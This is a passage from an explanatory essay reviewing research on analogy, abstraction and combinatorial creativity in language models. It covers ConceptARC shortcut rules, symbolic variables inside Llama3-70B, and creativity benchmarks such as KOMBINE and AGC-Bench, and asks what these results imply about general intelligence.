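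A memorized English alphabet cannot explain GPT-5.4's scores, because relying on it would produce answers like qau. Lewis and Mitchell's objection to GPT-4 therefore no longer applies to the best models, at least on these problems. Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet and a published design, so developers could have trained their models on similar puzzles. As with ARC, though, such practice would help with new puzzles only if the models learned something general. The stronger reservation is that the puzzles are narrow, since each one specifies what to compare with what, and the relations are few and simple.

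### Stories with the same moral

In stories, the solver has to find the relations herself. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs, and counts two as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one pair, a business founder tearfully recalls how hardship made him better, and a young presenter in a small village grows stronger with every obstacle.

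Each model read one story and rated 20 others by how closely they paralleled it. The researchers graded the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the analogous stories came out on top. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82, and two small Llama 3 models scored about 0.35. GPT-5.2 rated an analogous story above an unrelated one 89% of the time. The Llama models did so less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

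A small model might still contain information that it fails to use in its answers. To check, McGovern and colleagues trained probes, which are simple programs that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. On the stories, the best probe also scored 0.35, hardly more than the 0.32 they got by measuring the overall similarity between two stories' internal numbers. These models don't seem to represent the moral of a story in any form that a simple probe can find. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5.2 or Claude in this way, so nobody outside the companies knows what produces their much better rankings.

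The paper's title comes from a different task, finding parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. On this task, probes of a small Llama model scored 0.93, while the model itself scored 0.18. However, parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The researchers had also shuffled the phrases before giving them to the model, which removed that clue. The probes may have detected only where the phrases were, so the gap between the scores is poor evidence that the model had hidden knowledge of rhetoric.

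### Right answers from the wrong rule

One can also ask the solver to state its rule. ConceptARC suits this because its designers wrote down the idea each puzzle tests. Each idea is simple, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and several puzzles test it in different settings. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell built ConceptARC partly because they thought ARC itself might be too hard to be informative (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Mitchell found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC.

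Two years later, the best models' scores had caught up with people's. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did on 480 ConceptARC puzzles. With the grids written out as text, o3 solved 77.1% on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people. The models also had to state the rule for each puzzle, and the researchers judged whether it fitted the examples and whether it was the intended one.

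In one puzzle the solver sees a strip of colours and must give the one in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, put them in numerical order and take the second smallest. It could do this because the text version of the puzzle writes each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. If the strip reads 1, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5 and Claude's rule also gives 5. If it reads 5, 1, 8, the middle colour is 1 but Claude's rule still gives 5. The rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer on the test.

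About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini relied on an unintended or mistaken rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models' scores therefore overstated how often they found the intended idea, though most of their correct answers did rely on it.

Part of the difference may come from what the solvers saw. People saw colours, which have no numerical order, while the models read digits, which suggest numerical rules. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. When they ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases, so a model that takes a shortcut once may not take it again.

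The model might also find the answer some other way and make up its stated rule afterwards. The rules agreed with the grids in over 90% of the cases examined. That makes them a reasonable guide to how the model found its answers, although a rule made up afterwards could agree with the grid too.

When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. The best of them, o3, produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and 23.5% of the rules. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could state the rule and still draw the wrong answer.

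### Ten tests of one rule

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles. Each puzzle has three examples and ten tests, because a shortcut that works on one test grid will probably fail on some of the other nine. They tested only models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. The results therefore do not show what the strongest commercial models can do.

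The best of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten tests in 93.21% of the puzzles and all ten in only 23.17%. If the model either grasped a rule completely or missed it completely, both of those figures would be about 63%. If each answer had an independent 63% chance of being right, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these two cases, so the model probably had the full rule for some puzzles, and for many others it had a rule that worked in some cases or one that it applied carelessly. One wrong square fails a test, so careless mistakes lower the score a lot.

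Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of something, but 40% on putting things in order, 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. Ordering and judging sameness both require comparing several objects, which recalls Adam Chuderski's view that fluid intelligence depends on keeping track of relations. The low score on counting is harder to interpret, because the generated puzzles show the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid, and the models may not be used to that format.

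The researchers trained a small network from scratch on only these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the tests right. With 24, it got 77.4%, better than any of the language models, and solved all ten tests in 58.3% of the puzzles. So a network without any special machinery for these ideas can learn the rules, but not from the three examples the language models were given.

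Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. They recorded its state after it had read the three examples, then compared each puzzle with one that shared its operation or idea and one that did not. By chance, the puzzle that shared it would be closer 50% of the time. In one of the later layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving something, were closer 73.4% of the time, and puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's 16 ideas were closer 64.5% of the time.

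The model groups puzzles mainly by the operation they require, and less by the idea their designers had in mind. Both ways of grouping are conceptual abstractions, since each drops the details of particular cases. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations barely fell, to 71.6%, so the grouping does not merely reflect appearance. However, they note that they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles.

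### Changing the rule inside a network

Researchers have to change the information inside a network and see whether its answer changes to find out whether the network uses that information. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes the standard method. A model answers "Paris" when prompted for the location of the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" when prompted for that of the Colosseum. If copying the state of one part of the network from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that part helps to determine the answer. A probe cannot show this, because the model may not use the information the probe detects.

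Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules. Suppose the model reads "cat door cat" and then "lamp tree", and must supply the next word. The right answer is "lamp", because the third word repeats the first. The researchers found that the model works out such rules in three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words.

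1. In the early layers, some heads replace the words with variables according to how the words relate to one another. "Cat door cat" becomes A B A.
2. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of variables. After A B A and then A B, the next variable is A.
3. In the late layers, a third group looks up which word currently stands for A, and the model answers "lamp".

This is close to what Kenneth Forbus and his colleagues said a mind must have, since the variables record which thing plays which role, whatever the thing is, though no engineer built them in. But sameness and difference are very simple relations, which baboons and crows match in the usual animal tests. Llama3-70B's method here may not be the one a model uses to recognize that two stories share a moral.

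Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such variables come from. They trained networks from scratch on thousands or millions of strings like "cat door cat, lamp tree", using arbitrary symbols in place of words. The third symbol repeated the first in half the strings and the second in the other half. After training, they calculated the average difference in the network's internal state at the third symbol between the two kinds of string. They then added this difference to the network's state as it read a new string, without changing the symbols. If the network had stored the rule there, its answer should switch from "lamp" to "tree". They called the share of strings on which the answer switched the flip rate.

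| What they varied | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training strings | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different symbols | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of symbols that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

Networks trained on few symbols sometimes solved new strings without learning the rule. If "lamp" appears only in the first position during training, a network can learn facts about "lamp" instead of a rule about positions. Li and Webb tested for this by swapping the symbols' roles. Networks trained on 100 symbols with fixed roles then failed, while networks trained on much larger vocabularies still succeeded. With very long training, even networks that had seen only 50 or 100 symbols eventually developed the variables.

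The type of network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 100% in two cases and was about 90% in the third. A plain network with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. They conclude that varied data produces the variables and that no particular design is necessary.

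This evidence is limited because the small networks reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama3-70B and applied the rule in a different way. Nobody yet knows how the plain network applies it. The networks also needed many thousands of strings to learn a rule that a person would pick up from one or two. In her study of GPT-4, Mitchell points out that even very young children learn abstract rules from a few examples. The comparison is a little unfair, because children do not start from nothing, and a trained large language model can also pick up such a rule from a short prompt.

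### How a sofa can make a chair into furniture

Llama3-70B's variables don't depend on what the words mean. Other analogies depend on how similar two things are, as when a language model formed "friquishness" based on similarity to words in its training data. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of how training could produce this second kind of analogy.

Xu and colleagues train networks on facts such as "a chair is used for resting", "a sofa is used for resting" and "a sofa is furniture". They then test whether the networks classify a chair as furniture, a fact left out of the training data. They prove that a simplified transformer does so if training has given the chair and the sofa nearly the same internal representation.

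What a network learns about one thing can carry over to another when it represents the two similarly. Suppose it represents a sofa by the pair of numbers (4, 3). When it learns that a sofa is furniture, training moves the weights for "furniture" toward that pair, say to (4, 3) as well. The score for classifying something as furniture is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, so the sofa scores 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25. If the network represents a chair by (3, 4), the chair scores 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and the network classifies it as furniture too. If it represents a chair by (−3, 4), the chair scores −12 + 12 = 0, so the training on sofas has no effect on the chair's score.

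The order of learning therefore matters. If a network first learns that chairs and sofas are both for resting, their representations move together, and a later fact about sofas carries over to chairs. If it first learns what chairs are for and that sofas are furniture, training does not bring the representations together. In the simplified transformer, learning afterwards that sofas are for resting does not change this. The researchers tested the effect of order on language models of up to eight billion parameters by training them further on facts about everyday objects.

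| Model | All facts together | Shared use first, category later | Category first, shared use later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The percentages are the share of untaught facts that the models inferred. The predicted order always gives the lowest percentage, but it prevents the inference completely only in the simplified model, not in these larger ones.

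Xu and colleagues use the same theory to explain a failure to combine facts. A network may learn that Anna's teacher is Ben and that Ben lives in Leeds, yet fail to work out where Anna's teacher lives, because it represents Ben as an answer separately from Ben as a subject. When they added training examples that linked each such item to itself, GPT-2 combined the facts 99.7% of the time. Without those examples, it never did.

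Xu and colleagues define an analogy more loosely than Dedre Gentner does, as an inference from shared properties to a further one. Whales and sharks both live in the sea and have fins, so this kind of inference could lead a network to conclude that whales are fish. Xu and colleagues accept this because they measure whether a property carries over, not whether the conclusion is true. An account based on shared features has nothing like Gentner's preference for connected systems of relations, so it better explains how a network could extend a category to a similar case than how it could see an atom as a solar system.

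### Does a learned mechanism count as a component?

If analogy is necessary for general intelligence by definition, whether these models qualify depends on whether the definition requires the process, as Roitblat's does, or only its results, as Ng's does. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, draw a similar distinction between models that only function as the mind does and models that also share its structure. They put language models in the first group, along with aeroplanes, which fly but explain little about how birds do. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of human thought. It is not a reason to deny that the model is intelligent, since an aeroplane flies even though it works differently from a bird. It is also not obvious that the mechanisms are as different as they suggest, given that Llama3-70B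 turns words into variables and reasons over them.

These experiments appear to strengthen the claim that every general system must do something equivalent to abstraction. Li and Webb did not instruct their networks to form variables, and the networks could solve their training problems without them when the problems were uniform enough. When the problems became more varied, networks of different designs developed variables, and some of the networks without variables failed when the symbols changed roles. The argument from finite memory predicts this pattern. But the rules were tiny, and Beger and colleagues' results suggest that large models mix abstractions with shortcuts, so a system can match people's scores without abstracting every time. Like the argument from finite memory, these results support the need for abstraction more than the need for analogy.

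The claim that analogy or abstraction is necessary as a component depends on what "component" means. The heart is a component of the body because it is a distinct part with its own job, although it grew and nobody installed it. The groups of attention heads in Llama3-70B are components in that sense. But engineers who say that a machine needs a component for abstraction usually mean that they have to design one, and training produced these groups without anyone designing them. A trained mechanism is therefore evidence against the claim that abstraction must be built in, even if it turns out to be a distinct part.

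Someone who favors building in the ability to make analogies could reply that the transformer's designers had unintentionally provided the right parts. Li and Webb's plain network makes this unlikely for simple rules, because it had no attention heads. The defender could also say that people built the ability in through the data. Roitblat makes this argument more generally. He lists what people contribute to a language model, from the training texts to the number of layers, and argues that the machine only adjusts the parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

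Li and Webb did not build the ability into the learner by choosing how varied the strings would be, even though that choice decided whether variables appeared. Good teachers also choose varied problems. If doing so counted as building in the ability, then schools would build arithmetic into children, and hardly any human skill would count as learned.

The component claim is more plausible for a system that has to learn from as little experience as a person does. The small network trained on ConceptARC-100 needed 24 examples to do well, and Li and Webb's networks needed thousands of strings. A machine that had to learn such rules from scratch with only two or three examples might need some built-in machinery for comparing cases. Training it on enough other things first, as developers of language models do, might achieve the same result, and the existing experiments do not show which approach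 would work better.

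## How do creative-reasoning benchmarks use the claim, and what do they measure?

ARC puzzles and letter-string analogies each have one right answer, which their designers knew in advance. A scientist who connects two unrelated fields has no known answer to check against and may not even know that a connection exists. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks that require language models to come up with their own connections. They often justify these benchmarks with some version of the claim that general intelligence depends on combining ideas.

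### From the claim to a test

The usual argument for creative-reasoning benchmarks is that discoveries, inventions and works of art come from combining existing ideas in new ways. Since intelligence includes this ability, the argument goes, anyone measuring an AI system's intelligence should measure how well it combines ideas.

Researchers differ in how much they claim in the middle step. *AssoCiAm* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, counting creativity among the "essential capabilities required for AGI" and treating association, the linking of seemingly unrelated concepts, as its foundation. The paper comes closest to making creativity necessary by definition, because its reason is that creativity is a hallmark of human intelligence. That reason would not persuade someone who thinks a machine could be generally intelligent in a different way from people.

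Most other groups claim only that creativity is important. *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) calls it "central to scientific discovery, writing, and creative problem solving". *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) and *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both call it a "hallmark of human intelligence", but neither says that an AGI must have it. *ARCANA* makes a similar claim about analogical reasoning.

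An ability is worth testing if it is important, even if AGI doesn't require it. A drug company that wants AI to suggest new treatments, for example, has good reason to find out which model has the best ideas. On that basis, though, a low score shows only that a model is bad at something useful. To conclude that the model falls short of general intelligence, one needs the stronger claim that general intelligence requires the ability, and a test that measures it.

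AssoCiAm tests a small part of creativity at most. A model sees a picture of a cloud, beach or waterfall that contains the outline of some object, and picks the object from four, seven or ten options. Liu and colleagues took care to make the questions fair. They checked 70 questions from each of three older association benchmarks and found that between 16% and 24% were ambiguous. For example, the official answer for a round cloud might be "cat", because a cat can curl up. On AssoCiAm, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 35% of the time with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Even if creativity is essential to AGI, it doesn't follow that an AGI must be good at recognizing outlines in pictures.

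### Connections that a model has to find

CREATE is closer to the kind of thinking that interests scientists. In one of its 931 questions, a model has to connect the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One good answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner, both drove for the Toro Rosso team. The model should give as many different connections as it can.

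Wadhwa and colleagues score connections higher when few others share them. The actress Dakota Johnson has a stronger link with Antonio Banderas, her former stepfather, than with an actor who once appeared in a film with her, because she has had far fewer stepfathers than co-stars. A chain of links is scored by its weakest link. No model found all the strong connections, and models that spent longer thinking did not always do better.

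The questions depend heavily on knowledge. Someone who follows motor racing could answer the one about Vettel from memory. Wadhwa and colleagues also built each question around a connection they knew existed, so a model never has to find out whether there is one.

### Whales, mattresses and market colonies

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2026) introduces a benchmark, KOMBINE, that starts with pairs of things chosen at random. Its theory comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity. KOMBINE covers only combinatorial creativity, which puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the rules of a field, as when a Go program plays a move no expert had considered. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as non-Euclidean geometry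 did.

The researchers drew the pairs from a list of 283 well-known things in 21 domains, from gravity to soap. Models had to do three tasks, which the examples below illustrate.

| Task | Pair | One model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association: find a chain of true statements that connects the two | Radio and the Milky Way | Radio stations played the song "Vincent", a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*, whose swirls depict the Milky Way |
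| Analogy: find a chain of relations that holds for both, and use it to invent something | A blue whale and a mattress | The whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and the mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on skin flakes. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model invented a drone that removes the barnacles |
| Blending: find an abstract description that fits both, and merge them into a new concept | Adam Smith and bacteria | Both involve independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control. The new concept is a "market colony", which evolves its own rules of exchange |

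The analogy task is close to Gentner's structure mapping, and the abstract description in the blending task is what Fauconnier and Turner call a generic space.

The researchers scored each answer for usefulness, surprise and originality. Usefulness is pass or fail. An association passes if every link in the chain is true. An analogy passes if every link is true and both chains use the same relations in the same order. A blend passes if the generic space describes both things accurately and specifically, so "both exist" would fail.

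Surprise measures how far apart in meaning the connected things are. A small language model represents each word or phrase as a list of numbers, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. If "sofa" is (4, 3) and "chair" is (3, 4), their cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. If "volcano" is (−3, 4), its cosine with "sofa" is 0 and the distance is 1, so an answer that connects a sofa with a volcano is more surprising than one that connects a sofa with a chair.

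The originality score uses the same distance to compare an answer with other answers for the same pair. The researchers average its distances to the five most similar items in those answers, so an answer scores low if several models gave nearly the same one. For analogies and blends, they also score whether the invented concept is original, whether it makes sense, and whether the model built it from the connection it had found.

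An answer that fails on usefulness gets zero for everything else, so accuracy strongly affects the total. On the association task, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.4% for usefulness, 44.7% for surprise and 24.7% for originality, an average of 45.6%.

### Why photosynthesis is hard to blend with bread

The researchers tested 35 models and 75 people, whom they recruited online and screened for AI use. Each person worked on five pairs per task.

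| Share of answers that passed on usefulness | Association | Analogy | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, on average | 59.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| People | 22.1% | 32.9% | 12.8% |

Counting all the scores, GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 55.2%, GPT-6 Astra got 54.4%, and people got 13.7%, lower than every model. Analogies were easier than associations for people but harder for models.

The gap comes almost entirely from how often the answers were useful. Dividing the average surprise and originality scores by the share of useful answers gives the averages for useful answers alone. These were about 0.66 for surprise and 0.37 for originality for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.63 and 0.35 for people. The originality scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured people's answers against other people's and models' answers against other models'. Still, when people found a true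 connection, it seems to have been about as interesting as the model's.

Both groups found blending the hardest, and the pair photosynthesis and bread shows why. In GPT-5.6 Sol's generic space, gas spaces inside a porous structure controlled how energy changes form. That suits a leaf, but in bread the gas spaces result from the yeast's activity and don't control it. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass of carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange. That suits bread, but a leaf's air spaces don't form this way. Among the leading models, only Claude Opus 4.6 passed, with the idea that an activating agent (light or yeast) makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product. A stricter marker might have failed this answer too, because dough literally rises, while carbon dioxide and water rise only in the sense of gaining energy.

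Models that found a valid generic space, meaning what the two things have in common, went on to describe a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time. They struggle to find the generic space, which is an act of conceptual abstraction, and the researchers call this an abstraction bottleneck. This fits the theory that a blend depends on a shared abstraction. People's published scores imply that they also had trouble with the later step, since only about 60% of those who found a valid generic space also described a coherent concept.

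The researchers suggest that models may have trouble because they lack experience of the world, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, since people have plenty of experience and did much worse. They also suggest an explanation based on description length. In an analogy, one thing already has a structure, and the solver only has to describe the other in the same terms, whereas in a blend the solver has to construct a new, short description that fits both. This would make blending harder for any solver, which is what the results show.

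Models also tended to have similar ideas. About one in five of the 2,070 concepts they invented shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both used archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. The overlap was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for analogies. Models from the same company were more than twice as likely to overlap as models from different companies. A laboratory that asked a hundred copies of a model for hypotheses might therefore get far fewer than a hundred ideas. The researchers do not say how often people's inventions overlapped.

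### Can AI judges mark creative answers?

Most of these benchmarks use language models as judges because marking thousands of open-ended answers by hand would take too long. KOMBINE uses three to judge analogies and blends. To check them, one of the researchers marked 60 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. The researcher agreed with the majority of judges on 66% of 150 judgments, and on 75% of the 96 where all three judges agreed. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce agreement about half the time. Nobody checked whether a second person would have agreed with the researcher.

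A single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether the links in associations and analogies were true, and was instructed to accept plausible relations even if nobody could verify them. This leniency could favour language models, which are good at writing plausible statements.

Beaty and colleagues found direct evidence that AI judges score AI writing higher than human writing. In a collection of 718 short stories, some by people and some by language models, human readers rated the creativity of the stories by people at an average of 2.93 out of 5 and those by GPT-4 at 2.94. An AI judge gave the stories by people 3.09 and those by GPT-4 3.92. Beaty and colleagues then trained their own judge, which still scored GPT-4's stories higher, but by a smaller margin of 0.51.

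KOMBINE's comparison with people has other weaknesses. Anyone who skipped a pair got zero for it, and a person working through 15 strange pairs online has more reason to skip than a model does. The participants were ordinary adults, and the researchers think scientists and artists might do better. The ranking of models is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers counted only answers that all the judges agreed on. But each task had only about 30 pairs, so a single answer moves a model's usefulness score by more than three points.

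### One creative ability or several?

If combining ideas is a basic part of intelligence, a model that is good at it in one field should be good at it in others. AGC-Bench (July 2026) tests this by bringing together existing benchmarks. Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers, found 497 benchmarks of creativity, and ran 83 models on 67 of the text-based ones. They grouped these into brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language, and humour. In one problem, the model has to free a jammed metal drawer using objects such as a water bottle, a hand towel and an ice cube tray.

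Beaty and colleagues then applied factor analysis, the method behind Charles Spearman's general factor g, to the models' scores in the six domains. A single factor, which they call c for creativity, explained 81.5% of the differences between models. Random scores would rarely produce a factor that explained more than about a quarter.

The factor is related to other abilities but not identical to them. The models' overall creativity score correlated at 0.55 with their performance on letter-string analogies in shuffled alphabets, and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. After the researchers removed what the letter-string scores predicted, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining differences. Measured in standard deviations, telling models to "be creative" raised their scores about four times as much as letting them reason at length before answering,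 though the two experiments used different models.

A single factor doesn't show that models use one ability for all six kinds of task. If someone tested a group of toddlers and adults on running, spelling and arithmetic, one factor would explain most of the differences in their scores, because the adults would be better at everything. That wouldn't mean running and spelling use the same skill. The 83 models also vary greatly in size, and among those whose size is public, the larger ones tended to score higher.

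Hou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 17 models on eight tasks and scored quality, novelty and diversity separately. Doing well in one domain or on one measure rarely meant doing well on the others, and novelty sometimes correlated negatively with the other measures. The leading commercial models were about 15% better than smaller open ones at creative writing and logical reasoning, but no better at divergent thinking (producing many different ideas). These patterns are less certain with only 17 models, but separating novelty from quality probably matters too. AGC-Bench averages many kinds of score within each domain, which can hide a trade-off between being right and being unusual.

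AGC-Bench also compares models with people on five tasks, such as writing a short story or thinking of new uses for an object. The top person scored 0.65 standard deviations above average and the top model, Kimi K2, 0.53 above. People trailed every model in KOMBINE, but that benchmark compares average people with models, while this result compares the best of 201 people with the best of 80 models. The larger group had more chances to produce an exceptional score. People made up about 72% of all participants and roughly the same share of the top 30, so they were not overrepresented among the top scorers. The scores were based on novelty and diversity, without AI judges, and the models predate the GPT-6 generation.

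### Cryptic puzzles

Some designers test creativity with puzzles that have a definite answer but no obvious method. InsanityBench consists of ten handmade puzzles, some of which come with no instructions except to solve them. One is a picture that includes a sprig of thyme, a Z-shaped piece of wood, and several dice showing ones. Together they sound like "time zones", which is one step towards the answer. The creator wanted to capture the leaps that seem absurd until everything fits, as some scientific ideas did at first. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved one puzzle fully and another partly, for a score of 15%.

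A score from ten puzzles, each attempted once and marked by one person, is very rough. EnigmaEval is a larger benchmark of the same general kind. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 1,184 puzzles from puzzle hunts, which require creative problem solving and long chains of deduction from text and pictures. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 solved 39% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 37%, although Epoch AI notes that the leading models still scored near zero on the hardest set.

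These puzzles avoid the problem of unreliable AI judges, but they test the ability to work out what a puzzle's designer was thinking. A scientist studying nature has no designer's hints to follow, and no guarantee that an apparently absurd connection will mean anything.

### Do tests designed for people work on machines?

Researchers have also given language models creativity tests that psychologists designed for people. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the average distance between them. In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker finds a word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

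*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether such tests predict how creative a model is at larger tasks. Samuel Schapiro, who also led the work on KOMBINE, and colleagues gave four tests to 55 models and compared the scores with results on benchmarks of creative writing, scientific ideas, combinatorial creativity and the variety of a model's answers.

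There is reason to doubt that the Divergent Association Task measures creativity. A simple program scored 94.1 by repeatedly picking the word farthest from those it had already picked, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The program is not creative, so a high score can come from something other than creativity. The evidence that the test works for people is also limited. Its scores correlate moderately with those on a test of finding unusual uses for objects, which correlate only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements.

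None of the four tests predicted the variety of a model's answers. GPT-5.4, which scored highest on the Divergent Association Task, included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. The words within each list were varied, but nearly all the lists were similar to one another. Training a model to follow instructions raises its average score on this test but reduces the number of different words it uses over 40 lists from 296 to 97.

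The Divergent Association Task predicted creative writing even after the researchers controlled for general ability, measured with MMLU-Pro. The Remote Associates Test seemed to do so at first, but its correlations mostly reflected general ability and were no longer significant after the same control.

Schapiro and colleagues also proved that there is a limit to how much any test can reveal beyond general ability. Suppose a test has a correlation of v with a benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of R with general ability. The correlation between the test and the part of the benchmark that general ability does not explain can be at most

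v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²)

On one popular creative-writing benchmark, R is 0.87. If a test ranked and spaced the models exactly as this benchmark does, v would be 1 and the limit would be √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49. So if a creativity benchmark mostly rewards general ability, a test that matches its results can't measure something very different from general ability.

For KOMBINE, R is 0.61, so general ability accounts for roughly 37% of the variance in models' scores. Much of the rest may be creativity, but some is noise and some may come from how a model interprets the instructions. KOMBINE also uses semantic distance to measure surprise and originality. Because it requires usefulness too, a list of unrelated words, which can score well on the Divergent Association Task, would get zero. But the scoring still favours a true connection between distant concepts over a more illuminating one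 between closer concepts.

### What a score can show about AGI

KOMBINE's results make it hard to argue that this kind of creativity is sufficient for general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra scored about four times as high as people, but ARC Prize does not consider it an AGI. Llama 3.3, a much weaker model, scored more than twice as high as people. If these models are not AGIs, then either an AGI needs something else as well or KOMBINE does not measure the relevant kind of creativity.

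Combining ideas could still be necessary, but that claim would be in trouble if a clearly general system did badly.

Most researchers judge general intelligence by comparison with people, and only about one in eight of people's blends passed, so an AGI does not need to be good at blending random pairs on demand. A defender of blending theory can plausibly reply that people blend ideas easily when they have a reason to, such as when they understand a joke or picture a houseboat, and that a stranger's request to merge Adam Smith with bacteria is unnatural. But if the task misses this everyday blending, a model's high score is poor evidence that the model has the ability that matters.

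It's also possible that general intelligence needs only a modest ability to combine ideas. Even the model with the lowest blending score, Microsoft's Phi-4, found two valid blends in about 30 attempts. Every system on the leaderboard therefore has some of this ability, so the ranking cannot show what a system without it could do.

An experiment on a single model, modeled on the studies of patients with brain damage, could be more informative than a ranking. Researchers could look for the parts a language model uses to find generic spaces, disable them, and test the model on unfamiliar tasks with no obvious link to creativity, such as learning a new game or debugging a program. If it did as well as before, that kind of abstraction would not be necessary for those tasks. If it failed, the researchers would have to check that they had not just damaged its memory or command of language.

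## Is inventing new concepts a separate requirement?

A model that blends opera with documentary film combines two concepts that people invented. Cao and Yang argue that inventing a concept differs in kind from combining existing ones, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to do both.

Cao and Yang distinguish solving problems within a frame, meaning a fixed set of concepts, goals and ways of checking answers, from changing the frame. For example, someone who knows only the positive numbers can subtract 3 from 5 but not 5 from 3, however skilled they are with positive numbers. Introducing negative numbers gives this subtraction an answer, along with all others like it. Cao and Yang's other examples include entropy, the gene and legal rights. A new concept doesn't need a new word, because people can give an old word a new and stable meaning, as physicists did with "work".

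### When a new concept is worth having

Almost any label shortens something, so Cao and Yang set two conditions, both based on description length, for telling a useful concept from a mere abbreviation. The concept must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition. It must also let the system solve some problems that it could not solve before with the same amount of searching.

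Suppose a system searches for programs by trying every one up to 40 bits long, about two trillion in all. Two of its tasks have 36-bit solutions that contain the same 20-bit procedure. A third task has a 60-bit solution that uses the procedure twice. The system then stores the procedure under a 5-bit name.

| | Without the stored procedure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 36 bits | 21 bits |
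| Second task | 36 bits | 21 bits |
| Third task | 60 bits, beyond the search limit | 30 bits |
| Storing the procedure | | 20 bits |

The total for the first two tasks falls from 72 bits to 62, so the procedure saves more bits than it adds. The third task can now be solved, so the procedure also meets the other condition.

Cao and Yang's formula treats an unsolvable task as having an infinitely long solution. Taken literally, this means the cost condition has almost no effect. If a concept makes the last unsolvable task solvable, it reduces the total from infinite to finite, even if the concept is very clumsy. The condition makes more sense if the totals cover only the tasks that the system could already solve, as they do in this example.

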